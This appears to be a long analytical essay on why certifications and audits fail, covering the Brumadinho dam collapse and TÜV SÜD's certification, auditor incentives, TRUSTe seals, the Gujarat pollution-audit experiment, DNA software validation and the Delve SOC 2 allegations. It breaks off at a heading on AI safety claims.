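factor of safety = strength available to resist sliding / stress that pushes the slope to slide

A slope with a safety factor of 1 is on the point of sliding. Engineers usually want 1.3 to 1.5, depending on the conditions they assume, because they can't know exactly how strong the buried waste is. TÜV SÜD based its certification on a factor of 1.09, according to Folhapress's *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). If the waste was 10% weaker than the engineers assumed, the true factor was about 0.98 and the dam should already have failed. A dam with a calculated factor of 1.3 would still have had a true factor of 1.17 with the same error.

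The strength in this formula depends heavily on water. Friction between the grains holds tailings in place. If the load changes slowly, water can drain out and the friction remains. But if loose, waterlogged tailings suddenly shift, the grains start to pack closer together and the load moves onto the trapped water. The grains then almost float, and the waste flows like a heavy liquid. Engineers call the strength in these two cases "drained" and "undrained". One dam can have two very different factors of safety at the same time, depending on which strength they use.

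Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, traced the dam's calculated factors of safety through decades of design documents. When engineers planned the fourth raising, in the 1990s, they got factors below what they considered ideal. They also saw water seeping from the face of the dam, which they called "not recommended for the safety of the dam". The designers of the sixth raising got factors lower than required, yet Vale raised the dam four more times after that. The designers of the seventh found their factors acceptable, and the available documents for the eighth contain no stability calculation. The panel attributes some of the changes in the factors to engineers assuming different strengths.

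TÜV SÜD's subsidiary was responsible for reviewing the dam in 2018. The most detailed allegation about why it passed the dam comes from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies. According to its *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*, the subsidiary reported drainage problems in March 2018, and Vale largely ignored its recommendations. TÜV SÜD's employees then allegedly noticed that the dam did not reach the necessary safety factor, and switched to new, faulty calculation methods instead of refusing to declare it stable. TÜV SÜD denies the allegations.

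Engineers can have good reasons to change the method. New drilling might show that the waste is stronger than older samples suggested, and an engineer who ignored this would be doing poor work. But if the engineers looked for a new method only because the old one did not give a pass, the final figure is less informative than it looks, because they would have kept whichever method produced a pass.

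### What the panel found and what TÜV SÜD replies

The panel concluded that the dam had been "marginally stable", meaning close to failure in undrained conditions. It was steep and heavy, and poor drainage kept its water level high. The waste had been deforming slowly under its own weight, and intense rain from October 2018 weakened the drier material near the surface. These two small changes were enough to trigger the collapse. The slope gave way in less than ten seconds, and about three-quarters of the stored waste poured out within five minutes.

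The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* notes that Vale commissioned the panel. That is a reason for some caution, though the main conclusion isn't favourable to Vale. The panel set out to explain the physical failure, so its findings don't settle whether the engineers who signed the declaration acted properly.

Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) prints a statement in which TÜV SÜD says the declarations its subsidiary issued for the dam were legitimate and followed the law and technical standards, and that the dam was stable at the time. It adds that the authorities inspected the dam in November 2018 and found no safety problems. The German parent company also says that it had no part in the declarations and that qualified engineers in Brazil made them. It has also argued that nobody has conclusively shown that the certification caused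 the collapse.

The claim that the dam was stable at the time is true in the sense that it was still standing, but people who live below a dam want to know whether it will stand through the next rainy season. The panel's findings partly support TÜV SÜD, because the rain that contributed to the collapse came after the declaration. But that rain was not extraordinary. The total was higher than in the previous several years but lower than in each year from 2008 to 2011.

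The November inspection was weak evidence that the dam was safe. Robertson and colleagues found no signs of distress in drone video taken seven days before the collapse, or in data from the radar and the instruments inside the dam. An inspector looking for cracks and bulges would probably have found nothing wrong whether the dam was sound or about to liquefy, so a clean inspection had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The calculation therefore mattered much more, because it was one of the few ways to detect the danger.

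### The contract with Vale

Vale was a valuable client for TÜV SÜD's subsidiary. Estado de Minas reports that the claim in Germany cites internal documents from May 2018 in which employees warned that TÜV SÜD could lose contracts with Vale if it refused the certificate. The claimants also allege that the company applied lower safety standards than international practice requires. According to Agência Brasil (2021), prosecutors in Minas Gerais allege that the subsidiary colluded with Vale and issued a false report while knowing the risks. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

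The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, gave a different account. In 2022 it charged Vale with manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates from 2016 onwards. According to NYU Law, the complaint alleges that Vale knowingly used unreliable laboratory data, concealed important information from its dam safety auditors and removed auditors. Vale denied the allegations and settled the case in March 2023 for $55.9 million, so the court did not rule on whether they were true.

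The SEC describes the auditors as partly victims of deception, while the prosecutors describe TÜV SÜD as a willing partner. They could both be right about different audits. Vale's alleged removal of auditors matters in either case, because the next auditor would know why the last one had gone. Brazil's mining regulator separately concluded that Vale had withheld information from it that could have prevented the disaster, so the regulator also relied partly on what Vale chose to disclose.

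### The trials in Belo Horizonte and Munich

The Brazilian criminal trial opened in Belo Horizonte on 23 February 2026, seven years after the collapse. Sixteen employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD face charges that include 272 counts of homicide, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). ECCHR is a human rights organisation that helped file a criminal complaint against TÜV SÜD in Germany. According to another headline, there are 17 defendants and the hearings are expected to continue until 2027.

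A federal court dismissed the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, in March 2024 because it saw no evidence of his involvement. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reinstated the case on 7 April 2026, according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026).

About 1,500 survivors and relatives of victims of the Brumadinho dam collapse, together with two municipalities, are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for around €600 million. The court follows German procedure but applies Brazilian law, because the harm happened in Brazil. It spent three days in May 2026 hearing a legal scholar from the Max Planck Institute explain when Brazilian law makes a company liable, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, the claimants' law firm.

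The court then scheduled hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December with three TÜV SÜD engineers, two Brazilian and one German, to find out what risks they identified in 2018 and what analyses the declaration was based on. A geotechnical expert will also assess the central technical question of whether a factor of 1.09 was sufficient. Último Segundo expects more hearings in the first half of 2027 and a ruling sometime that year.

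German prosecutors have moved more slowly. Relatives and two organisations filed a criminal complaint in October 2019, but by December 2026 the prosecutors had not brought charges, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*. Folhapress cites German media reports that investigators first went to TÜV SÜD's headquarters to collect evidence in 2024, and that the case could reach a ten-year time limit. The prosecutors attribute the delay to the case's complexity and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents.

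### Who pays and who gets hurt

The arrangement at Brumadinho was ordinary, whatever the courts decide about the case. The company that wants the certificate usually chooses and pays the certifier, while other people suffer if the certificate is wrong. The practical reasons are that the owner controls access to the site, and that a thousand people living downstream would find it hard to agree on an inspector and share the bill. But a certifier can then lose its customer by refusing a certificate, even when it is right to refuse.

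Suppose refusing a certificate would cost a certifier future business worth V. If it passes the unsafe item instead, there is a probability q that someone exposes the mistake, and exposure would cost it L. A certifier that cared only about money would refuse when

q × L > V

Suppose passing a dam is worth €2 million to the certifier (V), the chance of a collapse that exposes the certifier is 2%, and the certifier would then lose €50 million. The certifier's expected loss from passing the dam is €1 million, which is less than V, so it gains by passing it. If the collapse would also do €500 million of harm to people who are not part of the transaction, their expected loss is €10 million.

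Most inspectors presumably care about more than money, and many refuse certificates that they could profitably sign. But payment can also affect the judgement of people who think they are being honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Bazerman and colleagues suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. An engineer choosing between two defensible assumptions may sincerely come to prefer the one that keeps the client.

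Credit ratings provide some evidence that the amount of money matters. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The study was not an experiment, and companies that bring in more business may differ in other ways, but the inequality predicts this result.

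### Trying again until something passes

An owner can also get a certificate for an unsafe system even if every certifier is honest. The strict lift certifier described earlier passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so when 80% of systems are safe, a system it certifies has a 95% chance of being safe. Now suppose every owner who fails tries a second certifier that is just as strict, and then a third if they fail again. Each certifier judges independently and doesn't know about the earlier failures.

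An unsafe system fails all three times with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%, so it gets a certificate 48.8% of the time. Nearly all safe systems pass too. For 1,000 systems, the results are:

| | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | Share that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the first attempt | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Pass at the second attempt | 38 | 32 | 54% |
| Pass at the third attempt | 1.9 | 25.6 | 7% |
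| All certificates | 799.9 | 97.6 | 89% |

A reader who knows only that a system has a certificate should be about 89% confident that it is safe, compared with 95% when owners get a single attempt, even though each certifier is just as strict in both cases.

A system that passed after two failures (third row) is almost certainly unsafe, but its certificate looks the same as one from a first attempt. Much of the damage therefore comes from hiding the failures. If each certificate listed earlier attempts, readers could trust the 800 first-time passes as much as before and treat the rest with suspicion.

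These figures depend on the certifiers making independent mistakes. If all three use the same test and miss the same faults, an unsafe system that fails once will fail again, and shopping around gains the owner nothing. But owners can seek out a certifier known to be lax. If the third one passes 80% of unsafe systems, an unsafe system gets a certificate 87.2% of the time, and a certificate should raise the reader's belief that a system is safe only from 80% to about 82%.

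A second attempt is reasonable when the owner has fixed the fault and asks for a new inspection. The calculation applies to owners who change only the certifier, or who persuade the same certifier to change its assumptions. If TÜV SÜD's engineers changed their method because the first result was too low, their second calculation was a second attempt in this sense, even though the dam had only one certifier that year and the public saw only one declaration.

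Owners may not need to try several certifiers, because a certifier who expects a disappointed client to go elsewhere has a reason to avoid disappointing it the first time. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required clients to pay for ratings upfront. This makes the fee depend less on a favourable rating, but a client can still take its next job to another agency.

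### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

Some certificates are worse than useless, because products that have them are less likely to be good than products that don't. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this with seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, the best known of which came from a company called TRUSTe. Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm that ran automated checks on websites. Its software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

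Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compares more than 500,000 popular sites using SiteAdvisor's data, which marked 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy and 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained after he controlled for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type. Because only a small share of sites had the seal, these figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, meaning that trustworthy sites were less than half as likely as untrustworthy ones to have it. The seal was therefore a reason to trust a site slightly less, though almost 95% of certified sites were not marked untrustworthy.

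Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which happens when an offer attracts mainly the people the other side least wants. In health insurance, for example, people who expect to be ill are the keenest to buy. A seal that is easy to get has a similar effect. A famous shop gains little from it because customers already trust the shop, but a site whose owner plans to send visitors junk mail gains a lot, because they wouldn't otherwise give it their email addresses. If both pay the same for the seal and the certifier hardly checks, the junk mailer has more reason to apply.

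Several signs suggested that TRUSTe hardly checked the sites it certified. One of its requirements, an unsubscribe function for emails, was already required by federal law. A source that Edelman cites found only two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change its practices. Edelman gave an email address to one certified site, and the address then received 485 messages a week. Websites paid TRUSTe to certify them, so stricter rules would have driven members away.

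TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that on average 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. These figures suggest that TRUSTe did more than collect fees. But they don't answer Edelman's main point, because if bad sites were much more likely to apply, the certified group could still be worse than the rest after these rejections and changes.

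A better objection is that TRUSTe certified only how sites handled privacy, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking its rules. Edelman accepts this, but argues that ordinary users take the seal as a sign of good business practices in general. His results are therefore better evidence of how useful the seal was to visitors than of whether TRUSTe applied its rules correctly. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

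Edelman also found that a rival seal, BBBOnline, had limited but positive value as a signal. BBBOnline operated in the same market and also took money from the sites it certified, but its requirements were somewhat stricter. So payment by the examined party makes lax certification more tempting but not inevitable.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test whether incentives cause false certificates by changing the incentives and observing the results. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions.

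The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had safeguards on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But an audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to measure the pollution properly, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

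The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left half of them under the old system and put the other half, chosen at random, under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors knew that the probability of such a "back-check" was 20%.
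- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

All four changes affect the inequality above. An auditor with an assigned client and a fixed fee no longer loses business by reporting bad news, so V falls. Back-checks raise q, and linking pay to accuracy raises L. The chance of being checked at least once grows with each false report, just as an owner's chance of getting a pass grows with each certifier tried. If each report has a 20% chance of a check, an auditor who falsifies reports on ten plants has about an 89% chance that technicians will visit at least one of them.

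Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than much cleaner readings. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives created by who paid and who checked the auditors made the difference. If the old system had merely attracted dishonest auditors, they should have been dishonest at both kinds of plant.

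Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, according to an independent survey about six months after the last audit visit. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Few studies of certification measure whether anyone is safer, since most measure only what people believe or what auditors write.

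The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. The researchers have some evidence that linking pay to accuracy improved the reports by itself, but it doesn't come from random assignment. A government that copied only the central fund, for example, might get higher fees and the same false readings. The results also depended on a regulator willing to punish violations. Where a regulator ignores reports of violations, plants would have little reason to clean up even if auditors were truthful.

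The same design would be harder to apply to dams. A technician can repeat a pollution reading within a couple of weeks and compare the numbers, but two engineers can analyse the same tailings and honestly disagree about their strength. A back-check would still catch invented data or omitted tests. It could also show whether one firm's assumptions are consistently more favourable to its clients than other firms' assumptions are.

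### When reputation keeps certifiers careful

Certifiers often answer these worries by pointing to their reputation. A certificate is valuable only because people trust the name on it, so a firm that certifies carelessly destroys the value of its own certificates. In the inequality, a good reputation makes L larger, because a well-known firm has more future business to lose than an unknown one. This helps explain why certifiers can be reliable even when the examined party pays them.

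The people who rely on certificates can best keep certifiers strict when they see many certificates and quickly find out which were wrong. A supermarket chain that buys from hundreds of certified farms can test some deliveries itself and stop accepting certificates from a certifier whose farms keep failing. The farms will then want a different certifier, even a stricter one, because a lax certificate no longer lets them sell to the supermarket.

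Web seals lacked this kind of customer. Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive because some visitors are slow to learn that it is worthless, so websites keep paying for it. A certifier that starts with reputable members builds trust, and less reputable sites can benefit from that trust for years. TRUSTe's early history seems to fit this, since reputable companies founded it and it only later began to certify more controversial sites.

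Dams are an even worse case because they fail so rarely. Suppose each unsafe dam has a 2% chance of collapsing in any year, and a lax certifier has passed ten unsafe dams while a strict one has passed two. After five years, the lax certifier has about a 36% chance of having no collapses on its record, compared with about 82% for the strict one. The public would need decades of collapse records to tell them apart with any confidence.

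A certifier may keep most of its customers even after a disaster. In August 2019, seven months after the Brumadinho dam collapse, TÜV SÜD's chief executive said that the collapse had not damaged the company's order intake, according to Insurance Journal. Revenue from its other business was about the same as a year earlier. However, the company expected around €100 million in damages, legal fees and other costs, and it stopped certifying tailings dams. Seven months is also too short to measure a lasting loss of trust, especially if clients have long contracts.

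But TÜV SÜD's orders might hold up. It also inspects pipelines and power stations, whose owners mostly need a certificate that regulators and insurers will accept. If regulators and insurers keep accepting TÜV SÜD's certificates, the owners have little reason to leave. TÜV SÜD is also one of several independent companies with TÜV in their names. The public may not distinguish between them, so a careless company could damage the others' reputation while still benefiting from their good work.

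Outsiders can make reputation a stronger check on certifiers by publishing evidence before anything fails. TRUSTe neglected its public list of complaints for almost two years and updated it only after Edelman circulated a draft of his study. Back-checks could supply such evidence routinely if regulators published each certifier's results. In Gujarat, the researchers used back-checks to monitor auditors and set their pay, so the experiment doesn't show whether publishing the results alone would have been enough.

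## Audits that meet the standard without giving the assurance

The back-checks in Gujarat caught auditors who reported false readings. They would not have helped if the auditors had reported truthfully but the rules had let them measure too little. In 2022 Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of "audit washing", using an inadequate audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system. This can happen without anyone lying, and one of the best-documented examples is the testing of software that American crime laboratories use to interpret DNA.

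### What the DNA software calculates

A swab from a crime scene may carry DNA from several people, in unequal and sometimes tiny amounts. Laboratory equipment turns the DNA into a pattern of peaks, and an analyst often can't tell by eye which peaks belong to whom. Probabilistic genotyping software calculates how well different combinations of people's DNA explain the pattern. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) traces the software's first appearance in an American courtroom to 2009. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

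The analyst gives the software the crime-scene profile, a reference profile from a suspect, and several settings that depend on judgement. The most important setting is the number of people who contributed to the sample. Nobody knows the true number in a real case, so the analyst estimates it from the peaks in the crime-scene profile. People often share genetic variants, so a mixture of five people can look like a mixture of four.

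The software then prints a likelihood ratio. For a three-person mixture it might be

LR = P(DNA data | the suspect and two unknown people) / P(DNA data | three unknown people)

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means the data are a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not. It does not mean the odds are a thousand to one that he contributed, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. If the other evidence makes him as likely a source as each of 10,000 other people, the prior odds are 1 to 10,000. The posterior odds are then 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

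Even perfect software will give some innocent people high ratios, because their DNA happens to resemble the mixture. But if the software's probabilities are right, the average ratio among unrelated people who did not contribute to the mixture is 1, so at most one in 1,000 of them can get a ratio of 1,000 or more. A larger share would push the average above 1 even if everyone else got zero.

A laboratory can look for such errors by mixing DNA from known people and running the software on the mixtures. It must do such tests, called internal validation, before it uses the software in criminal cases. One aim is to find the software's operational range, the kinds of sample on which the laboratory has shown that it performs acceptably. Jin and colleagues treat internal validation as an audit, although the laboratory is testing a tool that it wants to use.

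### Five audits that could all comply

The standard for these tests is the AAFS Standards Board's *ANSI/ASB Standard 018* (2020), known as ASB 018. The board belongs to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, and the American National Standards Institute approved the standard.

Jin and colleagues searched the only central public collection of validation reports they knew of and found five, all about STRmix. Two came from New York City's laboratory (2016 and 2021), and the others from Colorado (2018), Palm Beach County in Florida (2019) and Maryland (2024). Judging by the number of laboratories that use STRmix, there should be around 100 such reports.

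The researchers listed every "shall" requirement for laboratories in ASB 018 and searched each report for passages that could satisfy them. Where the wording was ambiguous, they used the most permissive reading. All five reports could be read as compliant.

A strict assessor might disagree. For example, the researchers decided that a test on just two samples met the demand for "sufficient studies". One person did the compliance check. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, so they have expertise but also a professional stake. The result shows what the standard's wording allows, but five reports can't show how common poor validation is.

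Three of the reports were older than the standard, though, and a fourth did not mention it. If laboratories could comply without having seen the standard, complying did not require them to improve. Compliance is also weak evidence of a good audit if a poor one can comply just as easily.

### From the choice of tests to the published report

Jin and colleagues compared the reports with the standard's aims at five stages of an audit. The first problem was the scope. A court receives a ratio that an analyst and a program produced together, but when the Florida and Maryland laboratories tested how well the software identified people, they gave it the true number of contributors. In New York's 2021 tests, users underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Several of the software's false negatives, results that wrongly pointed away from a real contributor, came from mixtures of this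 kind.

The New York laboratory wrote that a trained analyst would notice such odd results and run the software again, but it did not test whether its analysts could do this. A memo from the Colorado laboratory's quality director shows that ESR, the developer of STRmix, submitted the validation summary and data. The people who chose the settings in those tests may therefore have worked for ESR rather than the laboratory.

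Next, an auditor should state in advance what would count as failure. The laboratories mostly described good results with words such as "high", "close" and "intuitive". In Maryland's worst results, the software wrongly pointed to 1.3% of non-contributors and away from 16% of real contributors, but the laboratory concluded that the program had performed as expected. The 1.3% might be harmless if their ratios were barely above 1, but if all were above 1,000, the rate would be 13 times the theoretical limit for unrelated people. A laboratory that had set a limit beforehand would have had to say whether its results were within it.

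The tests, which were the third stage, varied greatly in size. To measure how much the ratio changes when the software analyses the same data again, Maryland used one four-person sample and New York's 2021 study used eight samples. To test whether the software could tell contributors from other people, Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures and New York used 40. No laboratory explained why its samples were enough. Even if software handled all 17 mixtures correctly, its true failure rate on such mixtures could be as high as about 16% (the upper 95% limit). With 40 mixtures, the limit would be about 7%.

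The laboratories also left out some types of sample. All five tested accuracy only on samples that each contained one person's DNA, though the standard allowed simple two-person mixtures too. Accuracy here means agreement with a manual calculation or another program. Only Colorado and Maryland deliberately made mixtures from relatives, whose similar DNA is more likely to produce false positives.

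New York's 2016 report described some false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". This can be fair, because even a correct calculation gives some non-contributors a high ratio, but a defendant still needs to know which samples produce such errors. None of the laboratories responded to errors in the tests by ruling out any type of sample. Some treated ratios within a middle range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive, which keeps weak false positives out of court but not extreme ones.

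Outside experts could not easily find the limits, because the published reports often described the samples only as "varying" in their amounts and proportions of DNA. New York's 2016 report stated that non-contributors had received very low or zero ratios, but its graphs showed several false positives, and it did not print the exact values.

### What "consider" and "address" allow

Jin and colleagues trace many of these gaps to the wording of the standard. ASB 018 requires a laboratory to "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, to evaluate the settings that users choose, and to "consider" the effect of estimating too many or too few contributors.

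A laboratory can satisfy each clause separately. It can measure error rates using the true number of contributors, then enter a wrong number in another experiment and note whether the ratio rises or falls. The laboratory has then addressed accuracy and considered wrong estimates, but it hasn't measured how many errors the wrong estimates cause, which is what matters for a defendant.

The standard is similarly vague about limits on use. It describes validation as a way to determine the software's "limitations" but does not define the word or require the laboratory to list any. AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* explains limitations as the range of DNA profiles on which the program works effectively, but it also states that such factsheets are not meant to interpret any part of a standard. A laboratory could therefore disregard the explanation and still comply.

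While the standard was being drafted, a commenter warned that laboratories could satisfy it with "wholly inadequate" studies. In its published replies to comments, the AAFS Standards Board said the comment was not actionable because it gave no specifics. Other commenters did give specifics. One asked for explicit tests with one and two extra contributors, which the board rejected as too prescriptive.

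In the second round of comments, someone asked the AAFS Standards Board to change "should" to "shall" in the clause on the number of contributors, so that laboratories would have to test a range of numbers. The board agreed, but the clause still only requires laboratories to "consider" the effect.

The board's better argument for refusing to set a minimum number of samples was that any one number could be too high for some laboratories and too low for others. A laboratory might test a few four-person mixtures only to confirm that it should not interpret them in real cases, while one that plans to interpret them needs to test many more.

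Jin and colleagues suggest that a standard could keep this flexibility but require every laboratory to write down which samples it intends to analyse, what performance it would accept and how it decided that its tests were sufficient. Outsiders could then hold the laboratory to its choices. They also recommend that standards specify who must do each task, and that defence lawyers help to write the standards, because the laboratories that use them have reasons to want them loose.

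Vague clauses also make compliance easy to claim. Cybergenetics, which makes the other leading program, TrueAllele, responds to ASB 018 clause by clause in *TrueAllele Casework System* (2023). Its responses to the clauses on accuracy, user settings, contributor numbers and choice of samples all begin with "These studies have been conducted." They then refer to a table of more than 40 studies, seven of which cover wrong estimates of the number of contributors. The claim therefore has research behind it, but a reader would have to find those seven studies to learn how many errors the wrong estimates caused. Cybergenetics also claims compliance for every laboratory that uses TrueAllele, although each laboratory's compliance should depend on its own tests.

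Laboratories can earn a further certificate by complying with a standard. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* shows that a state laboratory had fully implemented ASB 018 by May 2025, and it also lists an "implementer certificate". The last provisions the laboratory implemented concerned documentation.

### How judges used the audits

Before a jury hears a DNA ratio, the judge may hold a hearing on whether the evidence is reliable enough. Under the Daubert standard, federal judges consider, among other factors, whether standards control how the technique operates. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court in Pennsylvania found that the software complied with ASB 018 and another body's guidelines. The court counted this in favour of admitting the evidence, according to Jin and colleagues.

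Under this factor, the court considered whether standards exist and apply. Its conclusion is little evidence of how well the software handles a particular kind of sample. Compliance was only one of several factors, so the case doesn't show that the court admitted DNA evidence because of a weak audit.

Other judges have looked at which kinds of samples the laboratory tested the software on. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024) and *United States v. Johnston* (2025), courts in California and New York excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had validated. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a Minnesota court admitted some results and excluded others after a similar analysis.

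These rulings show that an audit can protect defendants when it sets a boundary that a court can enforce. If a laboratory sets no boundary and describes its samples vaguely, a defence lawyer has to work out the boundary from the report, probably with the help of a paid expert.

### Hiring software in New York

Forensic laboratories must at least validate the software they use, but New York City's Local Law 144 gives employers considerable freedom to decide whether their hiring software needs an audit at all. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and publish a summary.

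The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group of candidates, by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of them:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The required calculation also leaves out age and disability. It doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a tool that chose candidates by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group.

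Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, in which Wright and colleagues examined how employers responded to the law. Student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Each of the other 373 might have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that theirs was not covered because recruiters made the final choice. Outsiders could not tell which, a condition Wright and colleagues called "null compliance". This also makes the law hard to enforce, because regulators can't order an employer to stop using a tool unless they know the law covers it.

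Published audits can satisfy the law and still assess bias incompletely, according to work by Gerchick and colleagues that Jin and colleagues also cite. The published ratios may also look better than those of hiring tools in general, because an employer whose tool scores badly has more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

### The allegations against Delve

The forensic laboratories appear to have done the tests they described. In March 2026 an anonymous newsletter writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of helping companies obtain security reports that described checks nobody had done. Delve sells software that it says uses AI to speed up compliance with security and privacy rules. Investors valued it at about $300 million in 2025.

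Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Large businesses often ask suppliers for one before sharing data with them. The accounting firm has to design its own tests and reach its own conclusions, because the report is meant to be an independent check on the company's claims.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claims to work for a former Delve customer and to have compared notes with people at others. The accusations draw on that experience and on a spreadsheet of confidential draft reports that had become publicly accessible. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that auditors signed them without checking. DeepDelver also alleges that customers could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.

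According to Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), DeepDelver claims that 99.8% of the leaked SOC 2 reports had identical text, including grammatical errors, with only the company's name, logo and signature changed.

Delve denies the allegations, saying that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent, licensed auditors write the final reports and opinions. AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, quotes the company as saying, "Draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence.'" Delve also says customers can choose their own auditor. It attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

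Shared text is weaker evidence of skipped checks than the 99.8% figure suggests. The STRmix audits also resembled one another, partly because the laboratories used the developer's reporting template, but that didn't mean they had skipped the tests. Identical errors show that reports share a source, but not whether an auditor later checked the contents. Identical test results from hundreds of different companies would be much harder to explain. The strongest evidence would be the auditors' own records of what they examined and when.

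DeepDelver, a writer whose company used Delve's product, says that the software offered a public web page listing the company's security measures before any work had begun, and that the list included data-recovery exercises the company never carried out. But the writer is anonymous and blames Delve for problems the company helped cause. By DeepDelver's own account, the company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it did not have time to rewrite them.

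DeepDelver also reports being told that no Delve customer had ever failed an audit. Companies often fix problems before the auditor arrives, so a high pass rate can be innocent, but it would be worrying if insecure companies passed too.

Inc. reports that several customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, said they were moving to rival platforms. *The Delve Scandal*, on the blog of Captain Compliance, another compliance company, says Delve also left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, on the little-known website WeMoral, reports a class action, but that claim needs better confirmation. None of this coverage reports a finding by a court, a regulator or an accountants' professional body. Customers and investors may leave a company to protect their own reputations, so their departures don't show whether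 Delve's reports were false.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies which relied on flawed certifications may be the ones that face liability; these could include companies that never dealt with Delve's auditors. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises anyone who receives a SOC 2 report to check which systems it covers, when the auditor tested them, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. It also recommends being suspicious if dozens of companies all report no security incidents. A single customer can't easily spot that pattern, because it usually sees only its own suppliers' reports.

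### A weak standard, a narrow audit and a false report

A lift inspection can go wrong in the same ways. If the standard is weak and requires the inspector only to "consider" the cables, an honest inspector can comply by glancing at them and completing the form. Under a stricter standard, the inspector might test the lift thoroughly but only when it is empty, and state this on the certificate. The certificate is true, but the audit is too narrow for a tenant who wants to move a piano. If the inspector invents the readings without visiting the building, the report is false.

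A reader can detect a weak standard by working out the least someone could do to comply with it. To detect a narrow audit, the reader has to compare the conditions tested with the intended use, as the judges did in *Ortiz* and *Johnston*. Somebody has to repeat the tests or inspect the original records to detect a false report, because someone who invents results can invent thorough ones.

The remedies differ as well. Back-checks could confirm every number in a validation report, but the court would still have results from only one four-person sample. Stricter wording in the standard would give the court more evidence. It would not by itself stop an auditor from inventing results, but it would make the invention easier to prove. An inspector who stayed at home can claim to have "considered" the cables, and nobody can show otherwise. If the standard requires the date, the load and the measured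 stretch of each cable, another inspector can go to the building and check.

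## Safety claims made for AI models

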